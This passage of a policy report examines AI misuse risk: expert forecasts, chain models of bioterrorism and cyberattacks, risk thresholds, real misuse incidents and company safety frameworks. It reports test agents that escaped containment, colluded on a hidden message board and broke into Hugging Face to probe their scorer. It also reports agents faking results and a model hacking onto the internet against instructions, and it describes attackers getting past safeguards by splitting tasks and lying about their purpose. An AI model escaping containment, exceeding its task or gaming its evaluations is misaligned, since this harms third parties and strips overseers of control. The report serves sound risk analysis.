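| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who presumably knew the most about the work, did worst, though the groups were small and this may be partly chance. It seems clearer that forecasters have erred in both directions. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Officials therefore can't correct expert forecasts by adjusting them all upwards or all downwards.

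Once they knew the result, 65 of the participants answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a small revision for such a large surprise, but it makes sense if beginners' laboratory skill is only one of several things that determine the risk. The forecasters' other answers fit that explanation. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill only about doubled the risk. (The question also covered accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which wouldn't become more common just because beginners had improved.)

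The second forecasts were also much closer together. The participants had seen one another's answers by then, and may have moved towards the group for that reason as well as because of the trial.

### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a chain calculation for one scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five makes a virus and causes an epidemic. It has six factors:

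expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money. L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection. R is the share of the people who could do both who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others.

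Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of the science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and helps them write attack plans that national security judges consider satisfactory. Without safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion.

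Several factors change at once in this scenario. Multiplying Righetti's rounded central estimates shows how much each change contributes.

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also become better at laboratory work | 0.69% |
| People without doctorates also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

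(The first and last rows differ slightly from Righetti's results, which come from simulations using the full ranges.)

A laboratory trial with science graduates could measure only the change in the second row, which triples the risk. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the last row, where Righetti assumes that more people will attempt an attack if they think they can succeed. Removing this assumption would lower the final figure by about 40%. The assumption is plausible, and leaving it out could seriously understate the danger, but no capability test can confirm it.

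Motivation is the hardest factor to estimate, even without AI. Righetti derives a rate of about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates from past cases of terrorists who sought chemical, biological or similar weapons. Known attempts to assassinate US presidents give a rate of about 0.1 per million people, and some of the forecasters surveyed gave figures as high as 100. Righetti settles on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for people with doctorates. Public records may miss plots that police stopped quietly or plotters abandoned.

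The model is also a reason to take short trials seriously. Paid volunteers have less time than an attacker could have, but Righetti estimates from terrorism cases and other evidence that only about 8% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for a year. AI would therefore greatly increase the number of successful attackers only if it helped people who give up quickly. Active Site's eight-week trial may be closer in length to a typical attempt than it first appears.

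Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and made their own estimates. In their median estimate, the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. They had read Righetti's draft first, so this is not independent confirmation. On some factors, individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty grew along the chain, from a factor of about ten for the number of potential attackers to about a thousand for expected deaths.

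The 1% figure is an estimate for hypothetical AI that reaches Righetti's thresholds, not for the models in the laboratory trial, which did not detectably raise novices' success with an easier virus. Because the calculation leaves out states and larger groups, Righetti thinks the figure may be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that reaches those thresholds.

### Models of cyberattacks

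Cyberattacks happen often enough to provide better starting figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The figures for attackers without AI come from records of past attacks and expert review.

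To add AI, Murray and colleagues asked people to translate benchmark scores into changes in the four factors. For one of the risk models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To scale up the process, the researchers also used language models in the role of experts. The language models gave similar probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, which is a reason not to substitute them for the human panel. Finally, the researchers repeatedly drew values from everyone's ranges and calculated the resulting damage each time.

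In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. AI contributed through all four factors, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. AI may also let the same criminals attack more often, so a test that measures only whether an attack succeeds would miss part of the effect. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they publish mainly so that experts can see where their views differ. They derived the effect of AI from only two benchmarks, and the experts' estimates diverged more on harder benchmark tasks, where new AI systems matter most.

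*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Righetti also works, examines a rarer event. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage in 2017. The main obstacle to building such a worm is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets it spread without anyone clicking on anything. The researchers asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers overcome this obstacle. Under that assumption, the group's median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The experts agreed that the danger is serious but disagreed about which release policies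 and safeguards would reduce it most.

### Deriving a capability threshold

Developers usually decide on safeguards by checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend deriving that threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate.

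The chain calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system add at most 0.002 expected epidemics a year, or one every 500 years. Apart from the know-how, the factors multiply to 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.03. If k is the share of attackers who master the know-how with the system's help, the limit is reached when

0.03 × (k − 0.1) = 0.002

which gives a k of about 17%. A developer could run a trial to see whether the system raises success from 10% to more than 17%, and add safeguards if it does. With a filter that removed four-fifths of the extra help, the threshold for the unfiltered system would rise to about 43%.

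The threshold, k, also depends on steps that the trial doesn't measure. It rises to 77% if producing and releasing the pathogen is ten times harder than assumed, and falls to 10.7% if it is ten times easier. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small increase, a trial would need roughly 26,000 people in each group. Tenfold errors are realistic, since the top of Righetti's range for the risk without AI is 70 times the bottom.

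Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds as one consideration in setting them. Even so, stating the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after a bad test result that the risk was acceptable. It also gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check them.

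### How far to trust the numbers

Critics doubt that such estimates mean much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that studies of how AI affects biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The largest trials came later, but they haven't filled the most obvious gap, the lack of a record of past attacks from which to calculate how often they happen. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so nobody can check whether experts who estimate the risk at 0.1% are better judges than those who estimate it at 1%.

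A single median also hides how widely the experts disagree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The way analysts combine forecasts can also change the result substantially. If four experts say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.4%. Officials who trusted all four equally and wanted to minimise expected loss should use the average, which depends mostly on the highest forecast.

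As with the expected-loss rule, a company that decides without numbers still assumes some implicitly because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, releasing a model necessarily means accepting some level of risk. A written estimate at least lets other people object to a particular step in the reasoning.

This reply is convincing when the decision is the same across the plausible range. Righetti puts the expected yearly damage from AI that reached the thresholds at $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that halved the damage would be worth at least $5 billion a year, so if it cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile anywhere in that range. If a halt to training cost $200 billion a year and also halved the damage, it would prevent only $5 billion of damage a year at the bottom of the range but $500 billion at the top. In that case the critics are right that the decision can't be settled with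 the model.

### How much risk is acceptable

Better estimates would not settle where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that setting any risk threshold requires judging how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of these. Regulators in other industries have made such judgements. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Two limits like these might suit AI better than a single figure, because regulators could use their judgement on risks that fall between them.

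Flight-hours and plant-years are also natural units for limiting risk, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If a regulator allows each of 20 models to add one epidemic every 500 years, together they could add one every 25 years. But if the models are interchangeable, an attacker needs only one, and the twentieth adds almost no risk. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry, but would then have to decide how to divide it between companies, and whether the first to release a model should be allowed to use most of it.

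Whether a developer stays within the limit also depends on which harms are counted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer could meet a limit on total risk by leaving scenarios off its list. Ziosi and colleagues also note that AI is changing too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a developer's list. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them, because the public would bear most of the harm.

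## What misuse reports and real incidents show

Risk models depend on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack and how many will succeed. Real incidents can replace some of those guesses with evidence. People have used AI to steal data and to spy on governments. In other incidents, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have done things nobody authorised. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. These incidents are strong evidence that AI can do most of the work in a real cyberattack, but weak evidence about biology, where the published cases involve scientists whose aims are unclear.

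### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

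The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

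Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't measure how much less the group would have stolen without Claude. The group had plenty of resources, could perhaps have used more human hackers, and relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

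The campaign is evidence for most steps of the cyber pathway. People with harmful aims got access to a model, got past its safeguards, and breached some victims' defences. The damage is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't name the victims or estimate their losses. It also doesn't cite any outside investigator who checked how much of the work Claude did.

### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises four of its cyber cases.

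| Attackers | What the AI did | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Built phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, and rebuilt malware when security software detected it | Email from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Searched for exposed passwords, explored networks and copied data | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data from about 200 customers of another company |
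| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Student data from an education company, citizens' names and addresses from a government agency |
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped write an exploit, ran teams of agents, and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

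The activist is the best example of what AI might add. They ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which let software use a model at the owner's expense. Anthropic says such a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody can compare the activist with a similar activist who had no AI.

The attackers mostly used familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, though the activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software. AI mainly made the attacks faster and let fewer people carry them out. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic cautions that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step. Evaluators who test only what a model can do alone could therefore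 underestimate the harm it might contribute to.

Outside evidence supports parts of this account. In July 2026 Microsoft described the method the Russian-speaking group used to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic's identification of the group agrees with earlier public reporting. Both make it more credible that the attacks happened, but neither confirms how much of the work Claude did.

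Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Their safeguards may have kept attackers out, or attackers may have found other models good enough. All the damage in the table came from attackers using Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so restricting only the most capable models would not have prevented it.

### Biological and chemical cases

The same report describes five cases of researchers using Claude for biology that could also contribute to weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and concealed their location. The platform's developer later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

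A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited this work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judges that Claude's help was mostly clerical. A third used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two redesigned toxins, and the filter mostly did not block them because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

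These cases show that people with expertise, and in some cases probably laboratories and virus samples, want to use the models and will evade controls to do so, but they don't show that anyone is building a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. The word "blocked" in the headline fits only some of the cases.

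*Нейросеть научила пользователей изготавливать оружие массового поражения* (Lenta.ru, 2026), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that in February 2026 ChatGPT gave users step-by-step instructions for ricin and for a weapon based on the measles virus. Experts who reviewed the answers considered them accurate. This is evidence that safeguards failed, but the summary mentions no attack. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posed as ordinary users to test the safeguards of four leading chatbots, and got all four to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

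None of these sources documents an attempted or completed biological or chemical attack in which AI helped. Such a case may still exist, because police may not know what a suspect asked a chatbot, or may be withholding it until a trial. The closest case in the news involves explosives. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) describes a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" that led to the evacuation of 80 properties.

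Ricin cases show how hard it would be to interpret a first case of AI-assisted misuse. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists incidents going back to 1978, including that of an Ohio man who admitted after his arrest in 2011 that he had made the poison ten years earlier. In 2026 a grand jury indicted another Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). The reported charges concern possession and don't establish how he got it. Even if a suspect had consulted a chatbot, investigators would need to ask whether a search engine would have been as useful. Because ricin doesn't spread from person to person, the answer would also provide little evidence about epidemics.

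Anthropic's report includes one attempt to build a physical weapon that reached a field test. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group struggled with the physical stage even though it already had hardware and engineering experience. The case also suggests that AI can help people recover from failure.

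### The breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8 by exploiting an unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use for installing software. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get inside. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in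 less than 13 hours. One agent modified a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied why this happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

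Many of the agents' tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and believe that OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected. An earlier account in Fortune (2026) said the agents were searching for the test's answers. On either account, nobody had told them to attack another company, and some joined in even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their task.

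This incident is much better verified than the misuse cases. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 20 the two companies discovered that they had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential information. They also relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's own report.

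OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that it could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over the software-installation service. They repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings, so inadequate supervision contributed to the failure.

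There have been other cases like this. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The total includes both serious and minor behaviour, so it is not a count of break-ins. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and hacked its way onto the internet to publish them.

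### How far the cyber pathway is established

The simulated attacks did not show whether models could defeat an organisation that was defending itself. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents running without their usual safeguards could do so against at least one real company. It does not show that a criminal could do the same with a public model, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and few criminals could run thousands of agents at once.

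GPT-5.6 Sol, the less advanced model in the breach, failed AISI's hardened simulation every time. But at Hugging Face, one of its agents read protected data with a credential it had found on the message board. A model that cannot complete an attack alone may therefore still contribute to one if other agents or people share what they have found, and most capability tests do not include such help.

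The agents' breach shows technical ability and a failure of containment, while the misuse cases also involve people who want to do harm. Together they leave little doubt that AI can carry out much of a real attack and that real victims lose data as a result. How much AI adds to the total damage is less clear. If a gang would have robbed 10 companies in a year without AI and robs 14 with it, all 14 robberies would count as AI-assisted, but AI added only four. ShinyHunters and similar groups stole data long before they had these models, and nobody knows how many of their recent victims they would have reached anyway.

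The most severe cyber scenarios also remain undemonstrated. The reported cases involve espionage, extortion and lost privacy, but no blackouts or deaths. They justify more confidence in estimates of everyday cybercrime than of a catastrophic attack.

For biology, the cyber incidents mainly show how someone could get access to a model's help. Attackers got Claude's help by lying about their purpose, splitting up their work, stealing API keys and buying accounts through resellers, and someone seeking a pathogen could try the same things. The biology researchers in Anthropic's report did use resellers. The later steps of a biological attack have no parallel in these incidents, because a cyberattack needs no materials or laboratory work. Very few people also want to cause an epidemic, compared with the many who profit from stolen data.

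### What developers' reports leave out

Developers can see misuse only on their own services. One of the Chinese weapons researchers whom Anthropic identified also ran another model on an internal network, where no developer could monitor its use. Developers can't monitor people who download open-weight models either, so published cases probably overrepresent users of the large commercial services.

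Counts of misuse are hard to interpret even on those services. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure would rise if the company hired more investigators or tightened its rules, even if misuse stayed the same. The cases it describes in detail aren't representative either, because it selects the most notable and novel ones.

Developers also decide what to publish, and they have reasons both to conceal embarrassing incidents and to advertise how powerful their models are or how vigilant they have been. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair for the biology cases, in which Anthropic withheld the names, countries and biological agents, saying that identifying the scientists could put them in danger. It is less fair for several of the cyber cases,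 where Anthropic published internet addresses and other technical traces that defenders can compare with their own records.

Much of this disclosure is voluntary. According to Transformer, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the incident in which its model published test results, and existing state laws might not have required even the Hugging Face breach to be reported.

The public almost never sees the attempts that safeguards stop, and even the developer seldom knows what they would have led to. In one Iranian operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. Someone Claude refuses might give up, try another model, or have had an innocent purpose, so nobody can count refusals as attacks prevented. But a low number of attacks doesn't show that the refusals were unnecessary, because effective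 safeguards would also keep the number low.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that the biological pathway is open, meaning that someone could use current AI to get all the way to an attack. If it is open, there is a 20% chance each year of a publicly visible case, such as an attack or a foiled plot in which AI clearly helped. If it is closed, there will be no such case. After a year without one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the pathway is open as

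(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 26%

The quiet year lowers the probability that the pathway is open by only about four percentage points, because even if the pathway were open, there would be an 80% chance of a quiet year.

The 20% figure matters a lot. It might be a 40% chance that someone makes an attempt, multiplied by a 50% chance that investigators discover and publicize the AI's role. If that second chance were only 5%, the chance of a visible case would fall to 2% a year. The table shows how the original 30% would change for different chances of a visible case.

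| Yearly chance of a visible case if the pathway is open | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 27.9% |
| 20% | 25.5% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 4.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Hazards in the bottom row of the table are more like email fraud, which many people attempt and many victims report, and those in the top row are more like a secret state programme. Better incident reporting would move a hazard down the table, so a year without reported cases would be more reassuring.

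The calculation also assumes that AI stays the same. If new models have a 5% chance each year of opening a closed pathway, the probability that the pathway is open is back up to about 29% after one quiet year. At 6%, this added risk cancels out the reassurance from the quiet year.

A year without a visible case would not change the decision in the earlier epidemic example, where safeguards were worthwhile above a probability of 0.4%. Suppose an open pathway means a 5% yearly chance of an epidemic and a 20% yearly chance of a visible case, while a closed one means no chance of either. The overall probability of an epidemic is then 1.5% before the year and about 1.3% after it. With no new models, it would fall below 0.4% after eight such years. Even then, removing the safeguards would be justified only if they weren't the reason no cases had appeared.

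## How AI companies turn test results into restrictions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began releasing progressively larger versions in May and published the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, and other people had built similar models. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay had achieved much, because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought the delay might set a useful precedent.

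Releasing a model in stages can reveal a frequent harm such as fake news, but not a rare disaster. OpenAI also had no published rule for when a model was too dangerous to release, or what would make it safe enough. Companies have since tried to write such rules in advance.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. Transformer describes an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the idea's early proponents. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological or chemical weapons, its developer would not release it unless a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

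The developer names a dangerous capability before any model has it, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold for that capability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies share commitments to halt development if the safeguards aren't ready.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it restricts nothing until a test finds the capability. But it then requires safeguards based on the hazard alone, without evidence that an attack is likely. If the threshold is badly chosen, the developer may restrict a model that adds almost no risk, or fail to restrict one that adds a great deal.

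Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### The proof each company demands

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a type of capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
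- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** the same people could not have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

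The first criterion requires a pathway to harm that someone can describe, even if no one has completed it. The fourth measures marginal risk against a fixed baseline, so a long series of small improvements cannot add up unnoticed. Anthropic similarly defines one of its biological thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria in 2025, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

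OpenAI sets threshold scores for its automated tests in advance, but a high score alone doesn't determine whether it restricts a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, including laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole, and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and wanted OpenAI at least to keep studying the risk. Persuasion might do great damage gradually, through millions of conversations, and criteria built around sudden or irreversible disasters are likely to exclude it. OpenAI later covered harmful manipulation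 in a separate framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends that, for the most advanced threats, all AI developers should have to make a strong argument that their systems will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow this recommendation alone. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

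Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below what it calls critical capability levels, so that it has time to prepare a response. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it. The September revision also added a critical level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

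None of the three companies waits for evidence of actual harm before restricting a model. OpenAI's written policy bases restrictions on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, while Anthropic recommends basing them on whether the developer has shown that the danger is contained. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI has also restricted models when it could not tell whether they had reached that level.

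### When competitors do not restrict

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

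Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will hold back until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

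OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause, under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

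The expected-loss rule partly supports these clauses. In the earlier epidemic example, at a probability of 2%, safeguards cost $0.2 billion and prevented half of a $2 billion expected loss. Suppose two companies have equally good models. If both have safeguards, the safeguards still prevent half the harm. If only one does, most blocked attackers switch to the other model, and the safeguards prevent only 5% of the harm. The table shows the total expected cost to society in billions of dollars.

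| | Company B has safeguards | Company B has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company A has safeguards | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Company A has none | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Even if both companies care only about the total, each should drop its safeguards when the other has none. They could then get stuck at $2 billion, although both would prefer $1.4 billion. Promising to keep safeguards if the other does helps them reach $1.4 billion, provided each can check what the other is doing. Allowing a company to relax its safeguards when its rival is careless saves $0.1 billion in this example, but it also gives each company a reason to judge the other careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies now measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

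Reactions to Anthropic's rewrite were mixed. GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise that a company would break under pressure provides little protection, but people who joined or supported the company because of it have still lost something.

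### Restricting what a company cannot rule out

Test results often fall between a clear pass and a clear fail. In October 2024, instead of relying on tests specified in advance, Anthropic required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it would have to act as if the model might have crossed the threshold, so inconclusive evidence now led to safeguards.

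Anthropic first acted on this in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The evidence included the trial in which people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written weapons plans as people without it. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training, but it had not confirmed this. It released the model with filters aimed at chemical and biological weapons and with better protection against theft of the weights.

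OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's biology tests at the time covered everything from the idea for a weapon to its release, including how to fix failed laboratory work. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its use for signs of weapons work.

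These restrictions left most users with nearly the whole product, so they were easy to justify on weak evidence. But neither company said how unlikely the danger would have to be to count as ruled out.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was different because Anthropic had evidence of a dangerous capability, not just an inability to rule one out. It reported that the model had discovered thousands of serious flaws in real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

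Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations for defensive work. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organisations got access to check important software. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it was ready to rely on for a general release, and planned to refine them first on a less dangerous model. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and acknowledged that it did not know how the model would do against well-defended organisations.

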